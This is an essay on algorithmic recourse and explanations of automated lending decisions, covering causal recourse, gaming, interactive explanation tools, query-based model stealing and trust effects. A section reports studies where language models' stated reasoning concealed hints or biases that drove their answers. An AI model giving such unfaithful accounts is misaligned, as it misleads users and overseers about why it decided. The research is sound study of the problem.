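Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for actions a person could take instead of altered versions of their record. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A conventional counterfactual would raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The applicant then reaches the threshold (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000) with a $10,000 raise instead of a $25,000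 one.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed inputs is generally certain to produce the promised record only if those inputs affect none of the others. Their alternative is to

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = approval,

where x_A is the person's record after action A and all its consequences. To calculate x_A, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each input depends on the others. Karimi and colleagues assume that these equations are fully known and that no hidden factor influences several inputs at once. Lenders rarely know that much about their customers' lives.

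Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Their better reason was that someone using counterfactuals to check a file for mistakes doesn't need a causal model, because a mistake in one entry need not alter the others. The loan applicant is in that position, and correcting her file would have no side effects to calculate.

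### Better scores and better borrowers

The applicant could get approved through what researchers call gaming. Suppose she borrows €2,000 from her brother, who doesn't report to credit bureaus, and uses it to pay off part of her recorded debt. The debt on file falls to 10, her score rises to 60 and the lender approves her, although she owes as much as before.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance by a model from improvement in whatever the model is meant to predict. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors according to their predicted risk of having Covid. Cough drops may hide a symptom and get a visitor through the door, but they do nothing about an infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having one. Their method recommends the cheapest action that makes real improvement likely enough:

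minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ.

Here Y = 1 means that the good outcome actually occurs (for example, the person repays a loan), do(a) means that the person takes action a, and γ is the required probability. Replacing Y with the model's decision gives ordinary causal recourse, which may recommend the cough drops.

König and colleagues argue that lenders and borrowers both benefit when borrowers become more likely to repay rather than game the model. A lender that promises to reward gaming commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong, but without that promise, borrowers may go to a lot of trouble for nothing. If a borrower has become more likely to repay, any accurate model's predictions will reflect the change.

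Rudin blames gaming on badly designed scores and would presumably fix the model rather than the advice. König and colleagues reply that manipulable inputs can be highly predictive, so relying on them less may reduce accuracy. They also concede that gaming may be justified when the model does something morally questionable. The loan applicant also has a reasonable excuse for gaming, because borrowing from her brother would only get her the decision she would have received if her file had been correct.

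### When the model changes

Suppose instead that the applicant honestly repays €2,000 over the next year. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model and raises the cut-off from 50 to 62. Her score is now 60, so the bank refuses her again.

Work on robust recourse tries to prevent this by giving advice that would survive such changes. For the applicant to be safe against any cut-off up to 62, she would have to repay €4,000 instead of €2,000, or earn €24,000 more instead of €12,000 more. Either way, the safer advice asks twice as much of her. In general, the task is to find the record x′ that minimises the worst case over a set of possible future models θ:

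minimise over x′ the maximum over θ of [ ℓ(f_θ(x′), 1) + λ · c(x′, x) ].

The term ℓ penalises a record that model θ would not approve, c measures the person's effort, and λ sets their relative weight. The sum is called the "price" of the recourse.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, asked whether robust recourse has to demand so much effort from applicants or whether existing algorithms miss the best solution. They limited how far a future model could differ in total from the present one and gave an algorithm that provably finds the optimum for models such as logistic regression. On a German credit dataset, advice from an older method, ROAR, required 21 to 100 percent more effort than theirs, depending on the settings. A good part of the extra effort attributed to robustness therefore came from poor searching. The applicant still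 has to do the remaining extra work to protect herself in case the bank changes its model.

The bank could carry that risk. König and colleagues said in 2022, following earlier writers, that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. The bank could promise to apply the old cut-off to the applicant for twelve months, which would protect her without asking her to repay another €2,000. It would then have to accept some borrowers whom its new model rates as too risky, so it may well refuse to make such a promise.

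### When many people follow the advice

Recourse advice can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) describe a company that screens applicants for programming jobs and advises some to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Some applicants use a tool that generates activity automatically. When the company retrains its model on these applicants, GitHub activity no longer predicts skill, so the new model gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice. A master's degree is a safer recommendation because earning one makes people better programmers.

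König and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate among people who had followed advice from either of the first two methods fell by nearly 80 percent after the model was retrained. Among people who had followed improvement-focused advice, the rate did not change in any setting. The experiments show that acceptance rates can fall sharply, but not that they usually do, because each setting had one input that caused the outcome and another that only reflected it. König and colleagues set the effort required for each change so that changing the second input was more attractive.

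Even sound advice can fail once a model is retrained. In one constructed example, some applicants have no degree, and their lack of GitHub activity reveals a lack of independence. They then earn degrees, which makes degree holders less qualified on average. Once these reapplicants make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with their new profile.

A lender could anticipate people's responses when it trains the model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for a stable model, one that would not change if the lender retrained it on the people who had followed its advice. On a partly artificial loan dataset and on data about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, such a model outperformed one trained without accounting for people's responses, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. It also reduced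 people's incentive to game it.

These results depend on Avasarala and colleagues' assumption that the causal relationships are known. In the Taiwanese data, their measure of true creditworthiness is the output of a statistical model, so "improvement" means a better score from a different model. Their proof that repeated retraining will settle on a stable model applies only when people barely respond to advice, although in the experiments retraining often settled even when people responded much more strongly.

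People who make real improvements may still be rejected when places or funds are limited. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) considers many people seeking recourse from the same provider, where one person's success can affect other people's outcomes and the advice they need. If a company interviews only ten candidates, however many qualify, and tells a hundred rejected applicants to get another internship, most of them won't get an interview even if they all follow the advice.

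### The ethical case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that trust and the ability to pursue plans over time, two parts of a good life, both depend on recourse. Plans are difficult to pursue if an institution can block them for reasons nobody can discover or do anything about. They call recourse a modally robust good, meaning that it delivers its benefits across a range of possible circumstances, not just the actual one. On this view, recourse matters even to someone whose loan the bank approves, because she can plan knowing that a refusal would not have been final.

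Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument requires advice that still holds when people act on it, so the results on retraining count against much of what current tools produce. Their idea of recourse also covers more than those tools attempt, because they mean a systematic way of reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates this with Robodebt, the automated scheme that replaced manual fraud detection in Australia's welfare system in 2016. Under Robodebt, the government demanded repayments that many people did not owe. Advice on changing their circumstances would have insulted these people, who needed the government to withdraw its demands.

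Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, think recourse is better understood as a recommendation than as an explanation. They judge it by the capability approach, an ethical theory that asks what people are actually able to do and be. Advice has value if it gives someone a real option, and since people's circumstances differ, it should include several different options. For example, an applicant with savings can repay €2,000 immediately, while one on a fixed pension cannot act on advice to earn more. Huang and Grote note that the options should also reflect how long each would take and what it would cost the person.

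### Who chooses the advice

The lender knows little about applicants' lives. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox. Recourse is supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet the lender ends up judging what would be best for them. To judge well, it would have to collect more information about their lives, which would reduce their privacy.

The decision-maker may also choose, from many true counterfactuals, those that serve it best. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025), whose argument Huang and Grote summarise, call this explanation hacking. A lender that sells debt consolidation could tell every refused applicant to reduce their other debts. One that does not want its records examined could talk only about income. A lender has the same freedom when it picks the comparison for a SHAP explanation, and abuse of it is equally hard to detect in both cases because everything the lender says is true.

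Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. This would rule out the most self-serving explanations. But the loan applicant's penalty came from the combination of a late payment and a debt above 10, and it is not obvious which of the two best explains why she was refused.

It would be simpler to give her all three counterfactuals, or to let her test changes of her own. Barocas and colleagues warn that this will eventually reveal the model, and that firms are unlikely to adopt a method that doesn't protect their intellectual property. Ustun and colleagues take the worry seriously and suggest calculating the minimum number of recommendations someone would need to reconstruct a model, citing an attempt to work out SCHUFA's old score by crowdsourcing. SCHUFA now publishes its criteria, so a company can evidently stay in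 business without keeping them secret.

Even well-chosen advice does not help someone who needed none. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse in lending is based on the assumption that the applicant would not have repaid the loan and must become someone who would. This is reasonable for many refused applicants, and the lender cannot tell from the score alone who the exceptions are. But its letter could still list the late payment as something to check, even though nobody can change it.

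Without that line, the loan applicant may do everything right and still end up worse off. She repays €2,000, reapplies before the cut-off changes and gets the loan. The new loan will probably raise her debt above 10 again, and the next time she applies, she will lose another 20 points for the other person's late payment.

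## Explanation as a conversation

A refusal letter is fixed, and the lender decides what it says. An interactive explanation is one that the affected person can steer. The loan applicant could ask why the lender refused her instead of approving her, follow up on the answer, test different inputs, or object that the answer rests on something untrue. A form with sliders can allow some of this, but a chatbot that only rephrases the letter allows none of it. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) calls explanations like the chatbot's "conversationally inert", no matter how faithful they are.

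A system can easily offer controls that do nothing. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, call this illusory agency and give the close-door button in many lifts as an example. They cite a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They would accept illusory agency only where little is at stake and alongside controls that do work. A lender's feedback box that nobody reads would fail that test, even if customers rated it well in a survey.

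### Why this and not that

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. They are selective, because people give one or two causes out of many. They are also social, because a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

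The answer depends on the contrast. If the loan applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and debt, the answer must be her late payment. If she asks about a colleague who has the same income and also paid late once, but owes only €10,000, the answer is her debt. A lender that computes a SHAP explanation chooses the contrast for her when it picks the comparison record. In a conversation, she can choose it herself and ask about both people.

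MYCIN, the 1970s program for diagnosing infections, already let physicians question its reasoning. When it asked about a patient, the physician could type WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN displayed the rule for which it needed the answer. Typing WHY again displayed the purpose of that rule, and so on up the chain of rules. HOW worked in the other direction and listed the rules behind a conclusion. These answers were faithful because the program displayed the same hand-written rules it used to reach its diagnosis.

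They still left out the reasons behind the rules, which a physician might want to know. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour growing teeth, but the rule did not mention this, so MYCIN could not give it as a reason. Someone who saw only the rule could not judge when an exception made sense. Similarly, a MYCIN-style program could show the loan applicant the rule that lost her 20 points, but not whether the rule is a good one.

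### What-if queries

A model learned from data may have no readable rules to display, but people can still run it. In a what-if query, the affected person chooses inputs and asks to see what the model would output. The software copies her record, changes the fields she picked, runs the model and shows the result. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from the desired decision and works back to the inputs.

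The result of a what-if query comes directly from the model, so it involves neither LIME's approximation nor SHAP's choice of comparison. It is faithful as long as the interface runs the same model that made the decision. But it covers only the record tested. If the loan applicant tries a debt of 11 instead of 12, her score rises from 38 to 39, and she may conclude that paying off debt won't help, yet a debt of 10 would raise her score to 60.

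*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) combines what-if queries with a search for recourse that the user can steer. It uses a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each input and some pairs of inputs. The loan formula has this form, with one contribution from income, one from debt, and one from late payment and debt together. This kind of model is simple enough to run in a web browser, so the score changes as the user drags a slider.

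The user can rate each input from very easy to impossible to change, set an acceptable range for it, and limit how many inputs a plan may change. The tool then looks for the cheapest plan that fits. In slightly simplified form, it solves

minimise Σ d(i, b) · v(i, b) subject to Σ g(i, b) · v(i, b) + gains from pairs ≥ −S.

Here v(i, b) is 1 if the plan moves input i to value b and 0 otherwise, d is the cost of that move, g is the number of points it gains, and S is the current score minus the cut-off. The loan applicant's S is 38 − 50 = −12, so a plan must gain her at least 12 points. Reducing her debt to 10 gains 22, of which 20 come from the pair of late payment and debt.

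Wang and colleagues asked 41 crowdworkers to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to find a plan they would be happy with. Only eight chose plans generated with the tool's default settings. The other 33 chose plans that reflected their own preferences, which a lender could hardly have guessed. Nine of the chosen plans treated the loan amount as impossible to change, and six treated it as very easy to change.

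The task did not require what-if queries, but 32 of the 41 participants made some. Only 39 of the 99 inputs they tested appeared in the plans they were shown, so people were often curious about inputs that the plans left out. Seven participants reported suggestions that made no sense to them. Under one plan, the applicant would have been approved by asking for 13 dollars more, and another participant found that the model treated a loan for a wedding differently from one for home improvement. The study had no control group and its participants had not really been denied loans, so it is better evidence of how people use such a tool than of how much the tool helps them.

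GAM Coach also produces a receipt, a file that records the date, the user's data, the chosen plans and a fingerprint of the model. The bank signs it digitally. An applicant who carries out a plan could later prove what the bank had promised, even if the bank has since retrained its model. The signature proves only that the receipt is genuine, so the applicant can rely on it only if the bank has also agreed to honour it.

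### Questions in ordinary language

Sliders work for someone who knows which input to move. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that accepts typed questions instead. (Slack also led the work on fooling LIME and SHAP.) TalkToModel handles a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into commands in a small formal language.
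2. The software runs the commands on the model and its data.
3. It inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.

For example, a user of a diabetes model asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel translates the question into three commands to select the patients over 30, add 10 to their index, and run the model. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent. If the user then asks about "those people", another command retrieves the earlier selection. When the user asks which inputs are most important, TalkToModel computes several LIME and SHAP explanations, alters the inputs ranked highest in each, and reports the explanation whose top inputs change the prediction most.

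The language model translates the user's question into commands but does not write the answer, so it cannot invent a result. If it mistranslates the question, however, the user gets a correct answer to something she didn't ask. The best translation model produced commands that exactly matched the right ones for 63.5 percent of test questions about German credit data and 76.8 percent of those about diabetes. For questions that needed unfamiliar combinations of commands, the figures were 44.6 and 51.2 percent.

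Slack and colleagues had 45 health workers answer questions about the diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a conventional dashboard of charts and menus. With TalkToModel they answered 86.2 percent of the questions and got 91.8 percent of those right, compared with 74.7 percent and 66.1 percent with the dashboard. If unanswered questions count as failures, they got about 79 percent of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49 percent with the dashboard. They were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel. Thirteen people with training in machine learning showed a similar pattern.

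Four years later, *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TalkToModel with a version that kept its model and explanation methods but used a newer language model to choose the commands and word the answers. Thirty laypeople tried both versions and answered 92.1 percent of questions correctly with the new one and 59.0 percent with the original. The original sometimes lost track of what "it" referred to, and some questions took several turns to answer. That may be why TalkToModel did so much worse here than in the earlier study, which used the same diabetes data.

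A language model that words its own answers can misreport a result, a risk that prewritten sentences avoid. On two test sets, 6.4 and 8.5 percent of the new system's answers differed from the software's output. Nguyen and colleagues stress that an answer can also match the software's output and still mislead, because the explanation method itself may be unfaithful to the model. For example, a chatbot can accurately report a SHAP explanation that is itself misleading.

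### The refused applicant asks

Suppose the lender gives the loan applicant access to a system like this, connected to the lender's formula and her record. She asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her. The system reports that a late payment on file, together with a debt above €10,000, took 20 points off her score, leaving it at 38 when she needed 50.

She has never paid late, so she asks what her score would be with no late payment. The system copies her record, removes the late payment, runs the formula and returns a score of 58, enough for approval. She asks whether her debt alone would have been a problem. It would not, because the test left her debt at 12 and she still qualified. After two or three questions, she knows that a single entry, which she believes is false, is keeping her from getting the loan.

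This worked because the system showed her the lender's record and let her change the late payment. If it had offered only sliders for income and debt, she would have found two ways to earn approval but would not have discovered the mistake.

She now tells the system that the late payment isn't hers. TalkToModel has a command for changing a value in a copy of the data, but none for disputing the original or asking who reported it. The 58 is hypothetical, and the refusal stands. Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Explainers* that interactive explanation should be a loop in which the system explains, the person responds, the explanation changes, and unresolved objections go to people with the authority to deal with them. Their position paper includes no experiment, but it identifies what is missing here. Someone at the lender has to look at the file. A chatbot that acknowledged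 her correction but changed nothing would be worse than one that said it could not take corrections.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

In all of these systems, the language model explains a different model, which it can query for the facts. Some organisations now let a language model make the decision itself, for example by reading job applications and recommending whom to interview. The same model then writes the reasons when someone asks for them. There may be no separate calculation for it to look up, and the reasons may sound convincing without having influenced the decision.

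*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways such an explanation can fail. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the decision, and an unsound one cites something that did not. In its example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who is good at solving problems, and gives the woman a 74 percent chance of being better qualified. If age or sex influenced that decision, an explanation that mentioned only their personalities would be incomplete.

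Researchers can find incomplete explanations by adding something to a prompt that may sway the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions and either preceded them with examples whose right answer was always (A) or hinted that the user favoured a certain answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models' step-by-step reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern or the hint, and gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

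Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before they answer. The researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that statements like "I'm uncertain" changed with the wording of the task even when the model's situation stayed the same.

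In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a bias in hiring decisions that they had not planted. When they asked models to screen job applicants and added realistic details, such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

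Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with planted hints depend on weaknesses that disappear as models improve, so that eventually there is nothing left to measure. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation and calculated

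gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, this gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The tasks included predicting which employees would leave and who earned more than $50,000. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, so self-explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

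But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly, and the average gain doesn't help an applicant who gets one of these. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Among the larger commercial models, size made no clear difference to faithfulness.

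If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that some fact was missing, one can also test that reason by adding the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers. For three small open models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, with an odds ratio of 3.57. For three other models, the effect was not significant. In another version of the experiment, adding even an irrelevant sentence to the option the model had criticised changed the choice more often than adding it to an option the model had not mentioned.

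In the pilot, about 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the text given to the model. The models were small, and stronger ones may well make fewer such mistakes. An applicant who is told that her application lacks proof of income can at least check whether she sent it.

An incomplete explanation is harder for her to catch, but the organisation can check for one with what-if queries. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one thing in the input, such as adding the word "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the decision changes, a faithful explanation should mention the added word. A lender could run the same application with and without the late payment, then check whether the reasons given reflect any difference between the two decisions. This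 comparison is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself, but the lender would have to repeat it a few times because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

### Understanding and over-reliance

TalkToModel and its successor helped people look things up while they were using the system. It is harder to tell whether people come away from a conversation with a better understanding, or with better judgment about when the model is wrong.

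*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. One group got the advice without explanations. The others could also get explanations from a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a chat run by GPT-4.

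| Group | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat that took up the user's own reasons | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but none made them significantly more accurate. The AI alone was right 70 percent of the time. People with the basic scripted chat were also more willing to give up a wrong answer when the AI was right, so they had not simply become gullible. But users of the most fluent system were the worst at keeping their correct judgments. They were also the worst at naming the inputs that mattered most, although He and colleagues took SHAP's ranking as the right answer, which is debatable. In their abstract,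 He and colleagues credit conversation with better understanding, but they found no significant difference when they tested that hypothesis.

These participants were in the position of the lender's employee, but the result also matters to the applicant. If she calls about the late payment and the employee consults a chatbot before calling her back, the employee may become more convinced that the refusal was right. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar effect in hiring, where people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more and made less use of what only they knew.

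Conversation may also add little to a well-written page of answers. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model of bicycle rentals, with charts showing how it worked. Some could question a chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups learned to predict rentals better than the model did, with no difference between them. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot, and many participants made little use of whichever help they had.

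Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, came closest to the applicant's situation by showing laypeople how a model had scored someone's request for a higher credit limit. In nine interviews, people read the explanations correctly but then drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. One participant saw that three inputs had counted against the customer and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them", which a SHAP explanation does not show. A chatbot that answered questions with another, more suitable explanation often failed to correct the mistake because it never pointed out what was wrong with the first conclusion.

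Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who later had to interpret new explanations without the chatbot's help. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the right response was "cannot tell". For SHAP explanations, people who had not used a chatbot recognised 28.7 percent of these questions, compared with 49.7 percent for people whose chatbot had only pointed out the limits and 65.7 percent for those who had also received the second explanation.

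People who used the chatbot also got better at the questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6 to 80.4 percent, so it did not just teach them to answer "cannot tell". But they had spent more time on the material, which may explain some of the improvement. They had to ask at least five questions about each of two examples, and real applicants may not be so diligent. The chatbot also pointed out weaknesses in the lender's explanation without being asked, and a lender that expects a dispute has little reason to build one that does this.

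### Why lenders ration queries

Enough what-if queries will reveal a model. Suppose the lender's interface shows scores, and someone guesses that the formula adds up income and debt and has a penalty for late payments that starts at a certain debt. Eight queries are then enough to recover it:

| Income | Debt | Late payment | Score | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 12 | no | 58 | a starting point |
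| 31 | 12 | no | 59 | income adds 1 point per thousand |
| 30 | 13 | no | 57 | debt subtracts 1, so the constant is 40 |
| 30 | 12 | yes | 38 | the penalty is 20 |
| 30 | 6 | yes | 64 | no penalty at 6 |
| 30 | 9 | yes | 61 | no penalty at 9 |
| 30 | 10 | yes | 60 | no penalty at 10 |
| 30 | 11 | yes | 39 | the penalty starts above 10 |

At most five more queries would locate the cut-off. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) used the same idea against commercial services. When the service returned exact probabilities, n + 1 queries were enough to copy a common type of model with n inputs. Copying takes far more queries if the model is more complicated or the interface shows only "approved" or "refused".

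Lenders also have to protect other people's data. A model often behaves a little differently on the records it was trained on, and Shokri and colleagues (2017) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that an outsider can use this to infer whether a certain person's record was among them. If the model was trained only on people in debt counselling, the outsider would learn that the person had been in debt counselling. A conversational system can leak data more directly. TalkToModel lets users select groups and ask about them, which is reasonable for a hospital's own staff, but a member of the public who narrowed the selection to the only dentist in a small town would learn about that dentist.

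The third worry is that applicants could game the model. The participant who discovered that it treated one loan purpose more favorably than another had found something an applicant could lie about.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool might be too transparent, but reply that the prospect of exposure could push lenders to build better models. They add that a lender can lock inputs that people could change without becoming more creditworthy, such as the number of credit cards they hold. Locking these inputs would be a reasonable limit on advice, but it would be better to let people test them even if the lender won't recommend changing them. Lenders already have to deal with applicants lying about their income, and they ask for payslips to check it.

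Other limits restrict the applicant less. The lender can make her prove her identity and start only from her own record, and it can block access to other customers' data. It can show the decision without the exact score, although she then wouldn't see how close she came. It can also cap the number of queries. A cap won't stop a competitor that recruits enough applicants and pools their results, but it makes copying slower and easier to notice.

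A cap on queries restricts what one person can find out about a complicated model. Bilodeau and colleagues used about 20,000 runs to test a ten-input model reliably, and no lender is likely to offer an applicant that many. A regulator or a consumer organisation could run such tests under a confidentiality agreement. An applicant needs far fewer queries to check one suspicious entry. The loan applicant needed only one to learn that the late payment had caused the refusal, so a cap of ten would have been enough, provided the lender let her change that field.

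## What explanations do to understanding, trust and willingness to appeal

An explanation can have at least four effects on the person who receives it. She may understand the decision better, see it as fairer, trust the decision-maker more, or be better able to do something about the result. Researchers and companies often measure one of these effects and assume that the others follow.

If the lender writes to the loan applicant that it considers income, debt and payment history and regularly tests its scoring for fairness, she may well find the refusal fairer and trust the lender more, although she has learned nothing about her own case. If it instead writes that a late payment on her file lowered her score by 20 points, she understands the refusal and knows what to dispute. But she also thinks the refusal unfair and trusts the lender less, so a lender that measured only trust would send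 the first letter.

This kind of reassurance has some official backing. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites guidance from Europe's data protection authorities on refused loans. The guidance requires lenders to be able to explain a score they rely on, but also suggests telling applicants that regular tests keep the method fair and unbiased.

Someone can also understand a decision and still be unable to act on it. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a lender tells a refused applicant that her credit history is too short and her debts too high for her income. To find out whether that is correct, she would have to check the lender's data, test whether changes alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues list wrong data as one of the grounds for reversal, but the lender's explanation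 gives her no way to check for it.

### Understanding and perceived fairness

Most studies measure understanding by asking people how well they understand. In *Information That Matters*, participants generally rated their understanding as high, but some explained their ratings in much more detail than others. A high rating may therefore reflect a good grasp of the system or only a feeling of having been told enough.

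*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study, compared several of these ratings. People who thought the procedure fair also tended to think it trustworthy (correlation 0.78). The correlation between procedural fairness and understandability was 0.23 and not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply about 60 participants, too few to rule out a weak link between fairness and understandability, but the link between fairness and trust was clearly much stronger.

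*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because its participants often equated "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones. They also tolerated errors more readily when the process seemed transparent. The pilot study may explain the difference. Its participants separately rated informational fairness, or how well the decision-maker informs people, and those ratings did correlate strongly with understandability. People may think a company explains itself clearly while remaining unsure about its procedure.

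Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer compared with human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach ran an online experiment in which 4,250 people read about decisions on refugee relocation, childcare places and university admissions, and found that the decisions seemed fairer when reasons were given. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that explanations significantly narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, but warns that too much information can overwhelm people. These results concern only how fair a decision seems, because adding a reason does not change the outcome.

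The type of explanation affects which problems people notice. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four types to more than 160 crowdworkers. Some made the model seem less fair in general, while others increased people's confidence in it. Which type was better at exposing unfairness depended on whether the unfairness ran throughout the model or arose in a particular case.

### Explanations with no content

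A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content, such as "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria". In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people were more likely to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if the stranger added "because I have to make copies" to the request. The phrase had this effect only when the request was small.

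*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises more recent experiments, several of them on automated decisions. In one by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations reduced people's uncertainty and increased their trust when the explanation seemed to come from a human, but not when it seemed to come from a machine. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that an empty explanation made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. But in other experiments, empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier or led them to trust a system more than they should have.

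It is therefore unclear how well people recognize that a machine's explanation is empty. Liu's and Lee's results are still a concern for lending, because an employee often passes on the machine's decision. An explanation that would not convince an applicant on a screen might convince her when an employee gives it by telephone, though neither experiment tested that.

Testing what people can do with an explanation is a better way to detect an empty one. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that people did significantly better on chess puzzles after receiving explanations they could act on than after empty, or placebic, ones. Researchers could test refused applicants in a similar way, for example by asking which entry in their file they would check first.

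### Losing in court

In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school publicised a study, conducted with Trinity College Dublin, that measured both trust and willingness to appeal. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

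On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These are substantial changes, but the release gives only averages, so we can't compare them with how much people's answers varied. Both averages stayed above 4, the middle of the scale, so people on average still leaned towards considering an appeal.

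Explaining how the AI system works in general reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, while explaining the actual recommendation reduced it by 0.93. Most of the effect therefore did not require information about the person's own case, which she would need to tell whether the system had made a mistake.

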